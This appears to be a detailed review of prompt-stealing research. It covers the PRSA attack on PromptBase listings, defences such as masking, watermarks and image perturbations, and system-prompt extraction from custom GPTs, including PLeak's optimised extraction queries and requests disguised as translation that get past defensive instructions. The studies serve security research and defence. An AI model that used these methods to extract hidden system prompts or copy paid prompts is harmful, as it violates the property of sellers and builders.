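The generation phase relies on the idea that guesses go wrong in similar ways for prompts of the same kind. To check this, Yang and colleagues had a model guess roughly 500 public prompts from their outputs. They ran each guess and scored how its output differed from the original output on ten features, including tone, structure, audience and purpose. Prompts from the same category tended to show similar differences. With emails, for example, the guesses mostly missed the topic, style and logical structure.

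An attacker can therefore practise on public prompts before turning to the one on sale. For the mobile-phone template, PRSA starts with public advertising prompts, each with one input and output. A model guesses the prompt behind each pair, runs the guess on the same input and scores the result's similarity to the original output from 0 to 10 on each feature. Any feature that scores below 9 goes onto a list, and in later rounds the model guesses again with instructions to pay attention to the listed features. This list, which the paper calls "prompt attention", is all that is learned. The model itself doesn't change, so an attacker can use a commercial model through its ordinary interface.

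PRSA then has the model describe in one sentence how each listed feature appears in the target's sample output, and write a prompt based on the sample and these descriptions. For the phone advertisement, the descriptions might mention chatty language, a catchy title, emoji and a row of tags, and the model would include instructions for them in its new guess at the prompt.

Learning the list seems to work better than writing one by hand. Yang and colleagues tried a fixed list of ten obvious features, such as theme, tone, style and audience. Its outputs scored 0.71 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.80 for the learned list. The gap in grammatical similarity was wider, at 0.69 against 0.88. The hand-written features were sensible, so the advantage must come from choosing features that suit the category.

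The attacker doesn't need many public prompts. The researchers collected about 50 per category, but performance levelled off at 10 to 12, and even two to four gave usable results. The public prompts also don't have to resemble the target. For 200 PromptBase prompts, the researchers generated practice prompts that were either very similar to the target or very different from it. Similarity helped only slightly. Having an unusual prompt therefore gives a seller little protection.

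### Pruning: replacing the phone with a slot

After the generation phase, the guess might read, "Write a colloquial advertisement for a smartphone, with an attractive title, emoji and tags, aimed at people who want to upgrade their mobile technology." It now includes the instructions that were missing but still works only for phones.

PRSA uses word2vec, which represents words as vectors, to find words in the guess that are close in meaning to nouns in the sample input. In Yang and colleagues' illustration, "smartphone" and "mobile technology" lie near "mobile phone", while "advertisement" and "highlight" lie further away. Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 become candidates for removal, with the closest first.

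Removing every candidate could damage the prompt, so PRSA tests how many to remove. It replaces the closest word with an empty slot, then the closest two words, and so on, up to 60% of the candidates. It runs each version and keeps the one whose output is most similar in meaning to the sample. With ten candidates, it would compare six versions. The paper calls this a "selective beam search", although the published algorithm only chooses where to cut a ranked list.

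In the example, the result might be an advertisement for a { }, aimed at people who want to upgrade their { }. The copy has two slots instead of the original's one. PRSA relies on the model to infer what belongs in each, which a capable model can often do from context.

A word's similarity to the input doesn't always mean it should be removed from the template. Suppose a template generates training plans for dogs and the sample input is "puppy". The word "dog" is close to the input, but a copy without it might also generate training plans for marathon runners. The search can't detect this mistake because it can only compare each version with the one sample, so the attacker won't know whether the copy works for other inputs until they use it.

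### Measuring functional consistency

The researchers had bought the original prompts, so unlike an attacker, they could compare the outputs of the original and stolen prompts. For each theft, they ran both prompts on two test inputs, three times each. They compared the outputs' meaning using the cosine similarity of sentence vectors, and their grammar by matching parse trees, which show how the words in a sentence fit together. For structure, they used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two statistical distributions are.

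Language models give a different answer each time, so even outputs from the same prompt don't match perfectly. The researchers therefore divided the similarity between the stolen prompt's outputs and the original's by the similarity among the original's own outputs. If the original's outputs have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another and the stolen prompt's outputs average 0.60 to them, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

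An attack counts as successful if it scores at least 0.75 for meaning, 0.75 for grammar and 0.90 for structure. The higher threshold for structure makes sense because unrelated texts score well on it. Outputs of the public practice prompts averaged 0.64 to 0.69 for structural similarity to outputs of the prompts on sale, but only 0.31 to 0.33 for similarity in meaning. Deng and colleagues' Prompt Significance corrects for this kind of effect by subtracting the score of unrelated pictures, but functional consistency has no such correction.

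### Results on 360 purchased prompts

The 360 prompts covered 18 categories, including advertisements, code, email, music and translation. Each category had ten prompts for GPT-3.5 and ten for GPT-4, and PRSA guessed each prompt using the same model as the seller.

Yang and colleagues compared PRSA with Sha and Zhang's attack, OPRO and output2prompt. OPRO is a general method for improving prompts in which a language model proposes new versions and receives a score for each. output2prompt, which Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov introduced in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), trains a separate model to reconstruct a prompt from many of its outputs.

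| Method | Success, GPT-3.5 prompts | Success, GPT-4 prompts | Similarity to original prompt, GPT-3.5 | Similarity to original prompt, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 4.4% | 17.2% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Sha and Zhang | 6.7% | 17.8% | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| output2prompt | 8.3% | 8.9% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| PRSA | 31.7% | 46.1% | 0.69 | 0.73 |

PRSA succeeded on about 140 of the 360 prompts, or 39%. The paper's abstract gives only the GPT-4 figure, which is higher. PRSA did much better than the alternatives. The public practice prompts had an average similarity of 0.41 to the GPT-3.5 targets and 0.44 to the GPT-4 ones. The older methods' prompts were hardly closer to the originals than these, and output2prompt did worse than the practice prompts.

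Having only one sample put the older methods at a disadvantage, though. Normally, output2prompt uses about 64 outputs per prompt, and OPRO also works better with several examples. The comparison fairly tests what a thief can do with a PromptBase listing, but it doesn't show that PRSA would still lead if every method had plenty of samples. On 100 custom GPTs, which an attacker can question directly, output2prompt's success rate rose to 39%, compared with 52% for PRSA.

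To find out how much each phase contributes, the researchers switched them off in turn on six categories:

| Version | Meaning | Grammar | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Pruning only | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Generation only | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Both phases | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

A plain guess, with neither phase, has average scores below all three thresholds. The generation phase alone raises the averages for grammar and structure enough to pass, but not the average for meaning, probably because the copies are still tied to the sample's subject. Only the complete attack has averages that pass all three thresholds.

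PRSA also had the highest median similarity rating from human judges. Yang and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, ten with doctorates in information security and ten ordinary users, to rate the similarity of outputs for 50 PromptBase prompts. The order was random, and the volunteers didn't know which method had produced which text. They often complained that the other methods' outputs included content left over from the original input, which PRSA's pruning phase is meant to prevent. Some also noticed differences in meaning between PRSA's outputs and the originals.

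GPT-4's ratings show more clearly what the copies miss. On a scale from 1 to 10, PRSA's copies of the GPT-3.5 prompts scored 9.2 for tone but only 7.0 for accuracy and 7.1 for completeness. The best of the other methods scored 7.6 for tone and 4.7 for accuracy. Tone runs through the whole sample, so a model can pick it up more easily than an instruction that affects one line.

### How far the success rate depends on the thresholds

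Yang and colleagues chose the thresholds that best predicted whether outputs were labelled consistent or inconsistent. Experts labelled some of the outputs, and ChatGPT, which was about 95% accurate, labelled the rest. The researchers tried thresholds at intervals of 0.05, and the best combination agreed with the labels 98.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the thresholds reflect a real difference in quality, although agreement can look high when most attacks fail. About 82% of attacks failed across all the methods and prompts in the main test, so on a similar set of labels, a rule that rejected everything would be right about 82% of the time.

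The structural threshold probably affects the success rate most. For GPT-4 prompts, PRSA's average structural score is between 0.87 and 0.89 in ten of the 18 categories, just below the required 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.85 could therefore turn many failures into successes, while raising it to 0.95 would probably eliminate most successes.

PRSA's lead is less sensitive to this choice. The older methods average only 0.64 to 0.67 for meaning on GPT-4 prompts, so most of their attacks would still fail with an easier structural test. The evidence for PRSA's wide lead over these methods is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can steal 46% of GPT-4 prompts.

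The 0.75 threshold for meaning also depends on the model that produces the sentence vectors. The researchers replaced that model with four others and checked whether 200 stolen prompts stayed in the same order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.70 and 0.72, so the rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs. The paper therefore describes the measure as robust, and it probably is for comparing methods. But the scores changed with the model, so anyone using a different one would have to set a new threshold.

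### What a theft costs

Yang and colleagues calculate the cost of a theft by dividing total spending on language models by the number of successful attacks. This gives $0.05 for a GPT-3.5 prompt and $0.48 for a GPT-4 prompt, compared with average prices of $3.77 and $4.15. Adding a rented server raises the costs to $0.08 and $0.51. Theft therefore costs 1.3% to 2.1% of the average price for GPT-3.5 prompts and 11.6% to 12.3% for GPT-4 prompts.

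The paper's server cost per theft looks too low. The paper allows eight hours at $1.66 an hour, or $13.28 in total. Divided among 140 successful thefts, this comes to about $0.09 each, three times what the paper adds. Even with this correction, stealing a prompt would still cost far less than buying one.

A bigger problem is that the attacker can't reliably tell which thefts have worked by checking the copies against the samples. Attacking all 180 GPT-4 prompts would cost about $40 in model fees and yield about 83 good copies, which would have cost $344 to buy. The other 97 copies would be faulty in some way. Someone who needs one particular prompt would pay about 22 cents for a 46% chance of getting it, and many people would rather pay four dollars to be sure. The faulty copies matter less to a reseller, as long as buyers don't ask for refunds.

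PRSA also needs less preparation than PromptThief, since it requires only a list of features for each category and no trained model.

### Mutual information: how much an output reveals

Yang and colleagues explain the difference between easy and hard targets with mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt p and an output y, it is

I(p; y) = H(p) − H(p | y)

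H(p) is the uncertainty about the prompt before the attacker sees the output, and H(p | y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely prompts. Identifying one takes ten yes-or-no questions, so H(p) is ten bits. If the output rules out all but 16, four bits remain, and the mutual information is the difference, six bits.

Some outputs reveal almost nothing about the prompt. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Modal Prompt Inversion*, give the example of a model that answers "50". The prompt could have asked for the number of US states or for 100 minus 50. An advertisement in the voice of a 1950s radio announcer reveals a lot more, because few prompts would produce it.

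Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to relate mutual information to the chance of a wrong guess:

P ≥ 1 − (I(p; y) + log 2) / log |S|

P is the lowest error rate any attacker could achieve, and |S| is the number of possible prompts, which the formula assumes are equally likely. In the example with 1,024 prompts, P is at least 1 − (6 + 1) / 10 = 0.3. If the output revealed only one bit, P would be at least 0.8.

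The inequality gives a minimum error rate, and the real rate can be much higher. An attacker left with 16 equally likely prompts would guess wrong 94% of the time, not 30%. However, the formula counts every guess except the original prompt as wrong, and PRSA doesn't need an exact match. If all 16 remaining prompts do the same job, a thief could use any of them. The inequality therefore supports the general idea that outputs are riskier when they reveal more about the prompt, but it can't be used to predict PRSA's success rate.

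For more direct evidence, Yang and colleagues took 200 marketplace prompts, generated outputs for five inputs each, and used sentence vectors to estimate the mutual information between prompts and outputs. Mutual information tended to be higher when attacks succeeded. A seller could make a similar estimate before posting a sample to check how much it reveals about the prompt. The researchers also used the idea to design two possible defences, masking parts of the sample and watermarking the prompt.

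However, these estimates seem to measure how openly the output expresses the prompt as well as how much information it contains about the prompt. The estimates rose when the researchers added PRSA's descriptions of the output's features. True mutual information couldn't have risen, because a description based only on the output can't add information about the prompt. The descriptions probably raised the estimates by stating what had been implicit, such as that the text was chatty and had a catchy title.

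The researchers also tried building a prompt from the listing's description and the section titles in the sample, but most of these attempts failed. Many samples had no section titles, and the titles in the rest showed what the text contained but little about how the seller wanted it written.

An attacker who can keep querying a chatbot can make up for answers that each reveal little, but one working from a PromptBase listing has only one sample. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) shows that reducing the error rate to ε takes at least log(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the information each answer reveals. An error rate of 1% therefore takes at least seven queries if each answer reveals one bit, or 67 if each reveals a tenth of a bit.

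### Where PRSA fails

PRSA has trouble when the output mostly reflects the input. Yang and colleagues give simple question answering as an example. Translation templates have the same problem, since the output follows the source text closely and may show little of the template beyond the language and perhaps the level of formality. Among the GPT-3.5 prompts, translation had the lowest structural score, at 0.75. Code had the lowest score for meaning, at 0.61, and music the highest, at 0.86. These differences are rough because each group had only ten prompts. Among the GPT-4 prompts, code scored 0.80 for meaning.

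The sample also can't reveal an instruction that didn't affect it. If the advertising template has a special rule for medicines, an advertisement for a mobile phone gives no sign of it. A ban on mentioning the price is almost as hard to detect, because many advertisements leave out the price anyway. The test with two inputs per prompt could easily miss such rules too, so some of the copies counted as successful may fail in unusual cases. A seller could exploit this by choosing a sample that shows the prompt's quality without using all its rules.

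### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and no one seems to have published a test of PRSA on current models. Yang and colleagues suggest that better models make theft easier, since PRSA and two of the older methods did better on GPT-4 prompts than on GPT-3.5 prompts. But in the GPT-4 tests, GPT-4 both produced the samples and guessed the prompts, so either role could explain the better results.

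In a separate test, Yang and colleagues guessed prompts with a different model from the seller's, and the results give less support to this view. Using GPT-4 to guess GPT-3.5 prompts reduced the score for meaning from 0.79 to 0.73, and using GPT-3.5 to guess GPT-4 prompts reduced it from 0.80 to 0.75. For these two models, matching the seller's model mattered more than using the stronger one. GPT-4's prompts may have been easier to steal because it followed its instructions more closely, which would leave more evidence of them in the output. If so, newer models may expose their prompts even more, and the success rates from 2025 probably understate what a thief could achieve today. This evidence is indirect, however, and sellers may also be writing longer prompts with more rules to recover.

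Tan, Shen and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, found that existing attacks do poorly on prompts from actual users, which differ from those in academic datasets in length, meaning and topic. They improved the results by repeatedly revising the guessed prompt so that it reproduced the output better. On METEOR, a measure of word overlap, the similarity of the outputs rose from 0.323 to 0.440, but the similarity of the prompts rose only from 0.207 to 0.253.

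Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, tried to recover the wording of the prompt itself. They generated text with the model they wanted to attack, reversed it, and trained a small model to predict each preceding token, so that it could work backwards from a response to the words before it. After further training on 400 real prompts and their responses, this model could reconstruct a prompt from a single response. They tested it on 100 short prompts, of around 25 to 30 tokens, using responses from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model.

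They report an exact-match score of 64.8%, compared with 25.4% for the best version of output2prompt. The score may count matching tokens. It can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because the average token overlap would then be at least 64.8%, and it was only 63.6%. The method recovered much more of the wording than output2prompt did, but its success depended heavily on which model produced the responses. The score fell to 17% for Llama 2, and exact recovery was also much worse for GPT-4o, although the reconstructed prompts stayed close in meaning.

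The same test included *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024), an attack that needs no training. A language model proposes several prompts and improves them over successive rounds, keeping the better ones. The attack's exact-match score was only 0.6%, but its prompts produced responses about as close in meaning to the originals as those from Suhail and colleagues' method, with similarities of 0.89 and 0.88. Both methods reconstructed complete prompts and could leave the subject in place, whereas a thief on PromptBase would still have to find the slot for it.

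## Masked samples, altered images and watermarks: protecting prompts on sale

A seller on PromptBase has to show buyers a sample of what a prompt can do, but that sample can also help a thief work out the prompt. An ideal sample would show the result while revealing little about the instructions, but Yang and colleagues leave how to make one to future research.

Some defences change the sample so that a thief learns less from it. Others use a watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner show later that someone copied the prompt. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the owner finds the copy and someone, such as the marketplace, acts on the proof.

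### Masking words in a text sample

Yang and colleagues tested the simplest defence for text, hiding part of the sample. They replaced randomly chosen words and phrases in the output with asterisks and ran PRSA on the rest. In their example, an advertisement opens by asking about phones that lag or run out of power. Masking removes the words "lag" and "lose" but leaves "halfway through the day", so much of the meaning and all of the chatty tone remain.

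Masking half the text lowered the stolen prompts' scores for meaning and grammar by more than 20%. A 20% drop from PRSA's usual averages would give about 0.64 and 0.70, too low to count as a successful theft. The score for structure hardly changed, probably because masking leaves the length and order of the sentences visible.

The masked samples were also hard to read. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts each word of a text. A perplexity of 50 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words. When more than 30% of the text was masked, perplexity rose above 50, which the researchers considered too high for users. GPT-2, the 2019 model they used, may handle asterisks worse than a shopper would, but few people would want to judge an advertisement with half its words missing.

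A thief could also adapt to masking by first asking a language model to fill the gaps, which such models do well. The test used PRSA unchanged, so masking may protect prompts less in practice than the test suggests.

Choosing the masked words more carefully might help, but the words that reveal the most about a prompt are often the ones that persuade people to buy it. Someone considering the radio-announcer template wants to see the 1950s voice and the joke about the product's drawback, and a thief needs to see the same details.

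Yang and colleagues suggest two other approaches, which they were still investigating in 2025. One is to make outputs less detailed. The other is to turn the prompt into a soft prompt, a sequence of trained vectors, so that its intent is harder to infer. A customer couldn't paste a soft prompt into ChatGPT, though, because it has to go directly into the model's internals. It would suit a company that runs its own model better than a seller on PromptBase.

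### PromptCARE: a secret response to a secret word

*PromptCARE* (Yao, Lou and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to watermark the prompt itself. It is meant for cases where a company gets hold of someone else's prompt and uses it in its own online service. The owner can send queries to the service but can't see the prompt behind it.

In one PromptCARE task, a model judges a film review by filling in a blank after it, perhaps with "wonderful" or "marvelous" if the review is favourable. PromptCARE trains the prompt so that when the review contains a secret trigger, a few words known only to the owner, the model fills the blank with one of the owner's signal words. These words are relevant to the task but uncommon. Training alternates between adjusting the prompt so that it still does its normal job and searching for the trigger that most reliably produces the signal words.

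To check a suspect, the owner sends 512 queries containing the trigger to the suspect's service and to their own. A statistical test, the two-sample t-test, then compares the words that come back. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two services really behaved alike. The decision rule is:

- If p is below 0.05, the services differ, and the owner concludes that the prompts are independent.
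- If p is 0.05 or more, the owner concludes that the suspect's prompt is a copy.

Researchers normally need a small p-value to support their claim, but under this rule the accuser succeeds when the test finds no difference. A test can also find no difference because it used too few queries or the answers were too noisy, and an innocent company would then count as a thief under the rule.

The rule worked well for soft prompts in Yao and colleagues' main tests, which used three small language models. All 36 p-values for independent prompts were below 0.05, and all 36 for copies were at least 0.93. The rule was less reliable for prompts made of ordinary words. Five of the 18 p-values for independent prompts were 0.05 or more, so it would have wrongly classified these prompts as copies.

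Results were worse when the owner had to hide the trigger from a suspect who filters out odd words. To hide it, Yao and colleagues replaced it with synonyms and moved it into the middle of the query. The rule would then have wrongly flagged four of nine independent prompts as copies and missed one of nine actual copies. They acknowledge that the method may be vulnerable to thieves who know how it works, and that it is less effective for short prompts made of words.

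### Why PRSA's copies escaped

Yang and colleagues used PromptCARE to watermark prompts in six categories and then stole them with PRSA. They checked only the successful thefts, so every copy they tested did the original's job. These were the average p-values over ten trials:

| Category | p-value |
|---|---|
| Advertisements | 0.0131 |
| Music | 0.0128 |
| Travel | 0.0030 |
| Ideas | 0.0005 |
| Email | 0.000015 |
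| Sports | 0.0000019 |

All six are below 0.05, so the rule found no copying in any category, even though it treats a prompt as a copy unless the test finds a difference.

PromptCARE assumes that the thief has the actual prompt, perhaps with some changes. In Yao and colleagues' tests, replacing up to three words of a four-word prompt with synonyms never brought the p-value below 0.19. PRSA's copies are new prompts, which Yang and colleagues compare to paraphrases, and other research has found that paraphrasing weakens watermarks. A simpler explanation is that PRSA has no evidence of the watermark to copy, because the response to the trigger depends on the prompt's exact wording and a normal sample contains neither the trigger nor the signal words.

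PromptCARE is therefore more useful against a customer who buys a prompt and runs it in a competing service. If the customer lists the text on a marketplace instead, the owner can buy and read it.

Even against someone who has the text, PromptCARE may be hard to use. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that such schemes check the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which most chatbots don't show. (This Yang is not the one who worked on PRSA, but two of the paper's authors also worked on PromptCARE.) The paper's own method, also called PromptCOS, needs only the chatbot's answers. The owner adds a few extra tokens to the prompt, which make the model repeat a chosen phrase when it receives a secret query. The repetition makes the phrase easier to detect despite the randomness in the model's answers. PromptCOS also adjusts some of the prompt's important words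 so that the prompt works much worse if a thief deletes the extra tokens.

The answers matched the intended phrase with an average similarity of 99.3%, and the watermark lowered the prompts' accuracy by at most 0.6%. But PromptCOS also assumes that the thief has the original text and changes it very little. It solves a practical problem with PromptCARE but gives the seller no additional protection against PRSA.

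### Covering or scrambling a sample picture

Sellers of image prompts can alter the sample in ways that would be awkward for text. Zhao and colleagues tested three simple alterations against their own attack, Prometheus: random noise, a jigsaw-puzzle effect, and the owner's name repeated across the picture. They also designed a stronger defence, PromptGuard.

| Protection | Prometheus's success rate |
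|---|---|
| None | 62.5% |
| Puzzle effect | 61.1% |
| Random noise | 58.3% |
| Visible lettering | 41.7% |
| PromptGuard | 27.8% |
| PromptGuard, after the thief changes captioning model | 67.9% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of all three simple alterations as minor. That is fair for noise and the puzzle effect, where a difference of four percentage points is just one of the 24 test pictures, but lettering prevented a third of the thefts that would otherwise have succeeded. Li and colleagues tested similar alterations against PromptMiner and found that none had much effect. They think this is because PromptMiner searches for a prompt that matches the picture's meaning, which these changes leave mostly intact.

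### Perturbations that mislead the thief's model

A subtler method is to alter the picture in ways that people barely notice but that change a model's output. Image models use pixel values to assign labels such as "oil painting" or "by this artist", and small changes across thousands of pixels can have a large effect on those labels. A defender with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes will cause the largest errors. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation.

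PromptStealer's developers built the first such defence for prompt sellers, PromptShield. They targeted PromptStealer's modifier detector, since a thief can correct a wrong subject by hand, and focused on hiding artists' names, which strongly affect style. The overlap between the recovered and original artists' names fell from 0.49 to 0.06, and human raters' scores for pictures made from stolen prompts from 4.45 to 1.85 out of 5.

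However, the developers designed the perturbation with full access to the thief's model. A perturbation made for CLIP Interrogator did not work well against PromptStealer. When they retrained PromptStealer on protected pictures, the human rating recovered to 4.05.

PromptGuard has the same weakness. It changes each colour value in the picture by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which disrupts the models that Prometheus uses to caption the picture and match phrases to it. This more than halved Prometheus's success rate. But when Zhao and colleagues switched to a larger version of the same captioning model, the rate rose to 67.9%, slightly higher than with no protection. The thief has an advantage because the perturbation is fixed once the seller publishes the picture, and the thief can then keep trying new models.

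### Protecting only the valuable phrases

Deng and colleagues designed a defence, TokenGuard, to make better use of the small changes that a perturbation allows. It ignores the most common tenth of modifiers, which a thief could guess anyway, ranks the rest by how much they contribute to the picture, and tries to hide the highest-ranked ones.

One version assumes that the seller knows the thief's model, and lowers that model's confidence in those modifiers. The other, which doesn't assume this, generates a second picture without the valuable features, then shifts the sample's internal representation towards that picture while keeping its appearance almost the same.

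Neither version did much against PromptThief, which tests its guesses on the real image generator:

| Sample pictures | Image similarity | Style Similarity | Prompt Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Protected, thief's model unknown | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Protected, thief's model known | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Protected, after PromptThief is retrained | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

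The perturbations were more effective against PromptStealer. Its Prompt Significance fell from 0.37 to 0.32 with the version for unknown models and to 0.27 with the other version.

TokenGuard can hide the phrases it targets. When the seller knew the thief's model, the similarity between the recovered and original valuable modifiers was only 0.01, but the similarity for the whole prompt was still 0.58. Deng and colleagues explain that modifiers overlap in meaning, so an attack can replace a hidden phrase with another with much the same effect. For instance, if the perturbation hides "volumetric lighting", the attack might still find "sunbeams through mist".

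PromptThief did slightly worse on protected pictures, but after Deng and colleagues repeated both training stages on such pictures, it did about as well as it had on unprotected ones. Retraining might cost about as much as the original training, but the thief could spread the cost over many protected prompts.

### A watermark in the picture's features

PromptCARE's watermark disappears when a thief rewrites the prompt. Deng and colleagues designed one that might survive, because it depends on the look of the images the prompt generates. A good copy has to reproduce that look, so it should reproduce the watermark too.

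An existing image model first turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its features. A small detector then scores the picture from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 means the watermark is present. Deng and colleagues train the detector on pictures with and without the features of the chosen modifiers.

The training adjusts only the detector and adds nothing to the picture, although they describe this as embedding a signature. The "watermark" is the style itself, so an artist who independently used the same modifiers might set off the detector. Choosing rare modifiers makes this less likely, but a positive result is still better evidence of a shared style than of a stolen prompt.

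The detector was 89% accurate on pictures from PromptThief's stolen prompts and 95% accurate on PromptStealer's. Compressing the pictures or changing their brightness made little difference, but cropping reduced accuracy on PromptThief's pictures to 77%. These results support the claim that the watermark withstands ordinary editing.

Deng and colleagues go further and call it "reliable and resilient" even when attackers adapt to it, but their own test does not support that. They retrained PromptThief with a penalty for prompts whose pictures set off the detector. The detector's accuracy fell from 89% to 71% with a mild penalty and to 61% with a stronger one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if half the test pictures carried the watermark.

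The adapted attack needed the detector's scores during training, so a marketplace could make the watermark harder to evade by keeping its detector private. Evading the detector may also make the stolen prompts worse, since the detector relies on features that a thief wants to copy. Deng and colleagues say the adapted attack remains strong, but their results for it cover only the detector's accuracy.

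They also offer mathematical guarantees, which are weaker than they may sound. One concerns how far a picture's features must move before the detector misses it. The calculation assumes that the score must change by 0.5, which is enough to reverse the decision for any picture. But a borderline picture that scores 0.55 needs a drop of only just over 0.05, so a shift about a tenth as large as the guarantee suggests could be enough to disguise it.

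The other guarantee uses a test set to put an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. For example, if the detector wrongly flagged 50 of 1,000 unrelated pictures, the true rate would be below about 6.3% with 95% confidence. This holds only for pictures like those in the test. Even a 5% rate would mean 5,000 false alarms in a search of 100,000 unrelated pictures, so a marketplace would need other evidence before removing a listing.

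### Why the two image defences conflict

A seller might use a perturbation to discourage thieves and a watermark to catch those who succeed. Deng and colleagues tested this combination and found that the perturbation damaged the watermark. Accuracy fell from 89% to 57% for PromptThief and from 95% to 39% for PromptStealer.

The likely reason is that the perturbation hides the features the detector uses. The detector's training data also included perturbed pictures labeled as unwatermarked, which would train it to classify such pictures that way. A seller who adds the perturbation loses most of the ability to prove a theft and gains almost no protection, since it barely hinders PromptThief.

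### What sellers and marketplaces do now

The protections in use are much simpler. Zhao and colleagues found the puzzle effect on one PromptBase listing and visible lettering on another. Individual sellers chose these protections, and two examples don't show how common either practice is. PromptBase's terms prohibit prompt theft, according to the same paper, but someone can still save a sample and try to recover the prompt elsewhere.

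Yang and colleagues reported their attack to PromptBase before publishing it. They advised marketplaces not to show full outputs and to temporarily remove the prompts most at risk. They said they were working with vendors on defences, but there is no public sign that any marketplace has adopted masking, perturbations or hidden watermarks across its site. For now, a seller of image prompts can at least put lettering over the sample, which costs almost nothing and did more to stop Prometheus than noise or the puzzle effect.

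## The GPT Store: inferring, extracting and copying custom chatbots

A seller on PromptBase chooses the one sample that a thief can study, but the builder of a custom GPT cannot control which answers a thief sees. The simplest attack is to ask the chatbot for its system prompt, which nearly always worked in the first large tests. Researchers have since automated the search for requests that work and learned to infer the prompt from ordinary answers. Inference can work even when the chatbot refuses to reveal its prompt.

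### Asking for the prompt

The first large test appeared in November 2023, the month OpenAI introduced custom GPTs. In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023) sent hand-written requests to 216 of them, 16 by OpenAI and 200 by other builders. With up to three attempts on each, they extracted the system prompt from 210, or 97.2%. All six failures were among the 96 GPTs without a code interpreter, a tool that lets the chatbot run programs. The researchers also tried to obtain uploaded files from 24 GPTs and succeeded with all of them.

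They then tested a popular defensive instruction. Four of them, all experienced in such attacks, each had ten attempts at a GPT that contained it. When the GPT had a code interpreter, all four extracted the prompt, taking between two and nine attempts. When it had no code interpreter, only one of the four succeeded, on the ninth attempt. The paper's text says that the experts got past the defence in every case, but its table shows three failures.

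Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, repeated the exercise on 10,000 GPTs between July and October 2024. Direct requests worked on 9,515. For the rest, they disguised the request as another task, such as translation, which worked on 161 GPTs, and on 217 more after they adapted the wording by hand. Together, these methods worked on 98.9% of the GPTs, though the paper gives 98.8%. The last 107 did not print their instructions, so Wei and colleagues asked each one what it did and how, then had it help write a prompt for a similar chatbot. They judged 54 of these reconstructions good enough to count.

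Wei and colleagues counted 2,157 of the GPTs, about a fifth, as having a defensive instruction. Direct requests worked on 77.5% of these, and disguised requests raised the total to 95.1%. These percentages are consistent only if the researchers assumed that every GPT that withstood the direct requests had a defensive instruction, including the 53 whose prompts they never recovered in any form. That assumption is reasonable, but some of those GPTs may have refused for other reasons.

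*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) found a slightly lower leak rate of 92.9%, ranging from 88.5% for image-making GPTs to 95.3% for programming ones. The researchers appear to have used one fixed request, without the follow-ups Wei and colleagues tried, which could explain the difference. The abstract describes an analysis of 14,904 GPTs, but the counts for each category imply that only about 4,650 were tested for leaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) covers 1,200 applications on six platforms, including the GPT Store.

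### PLeak: practising on a model the attacker controls

Writing extraction requests by hand takes skill, and a request that works on one chatbot may fail on another. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) automated the work in *PLEAK*. Their attack, PLeak, searches for a short string of tokens that makes a model repeat its system prompt, whatever that prompt is.

The attacker can't see inside the target application, so PLeak practises on a substitute. The attacker downloads an open model, the shadow model, and gives it a set of known system prompts, the shadow prompts. PLeak then looks for the query q that minimises

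L(q) = −Σ (1/n) log Pr(p | p, q)

The sum runs over the shadow prompts. Each prompt p has n tokens, and Pr(p | p, q) is the probability that the model, given p followed by q, responds with an exact copy of p. The loss L is low when exact copies are likely.

Copying a system prompt exactly is hard because every token has to be right. The system prompts of the Poe applications that Hui and colleagues tested averaged about 97 tokens. A model with a 90% chance of getting each token right would reproduce all 97 less than once in 10,000 attempts. At 99.9% per token, it would succeed about 91% of the time.

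PLeak makes the search easier by starting with the beginning of each prompt. It might first look for a query that makes the shadow model repeat the first 30 tokens, then extend the goal to 60, and so on. The beginning matters most because a model that has started to repeat a text tends to continue. At each step, PLeak uses the model's gradient to estimate how changing a token in the query would change the loss, then tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best. Computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals, so the attacker has to do it on the shadow model and hope that the finished query works elsewhere.

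PLeak sends several queries to the target chatbot and keeps the longest passage that two of the responses share, since text the chatbot made up would probably differ between them. To get past a filter that blocks exact copies of the prompt, it can also request the output in a slightly altered form and then reverse the alteration.

Hui and colleagues optimised four queries on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, and tried them on 50 Poe applications. Their method, PLeak, recovered 42% of the system prompts exactly with a single query and 68% when they combined the responses to all four. The best set of hand-written requests recovered 20%. When the researchers deleted every sentence of the responses that matched the system prompt, PLeak still recovered 30%, while the other methods recovered none.

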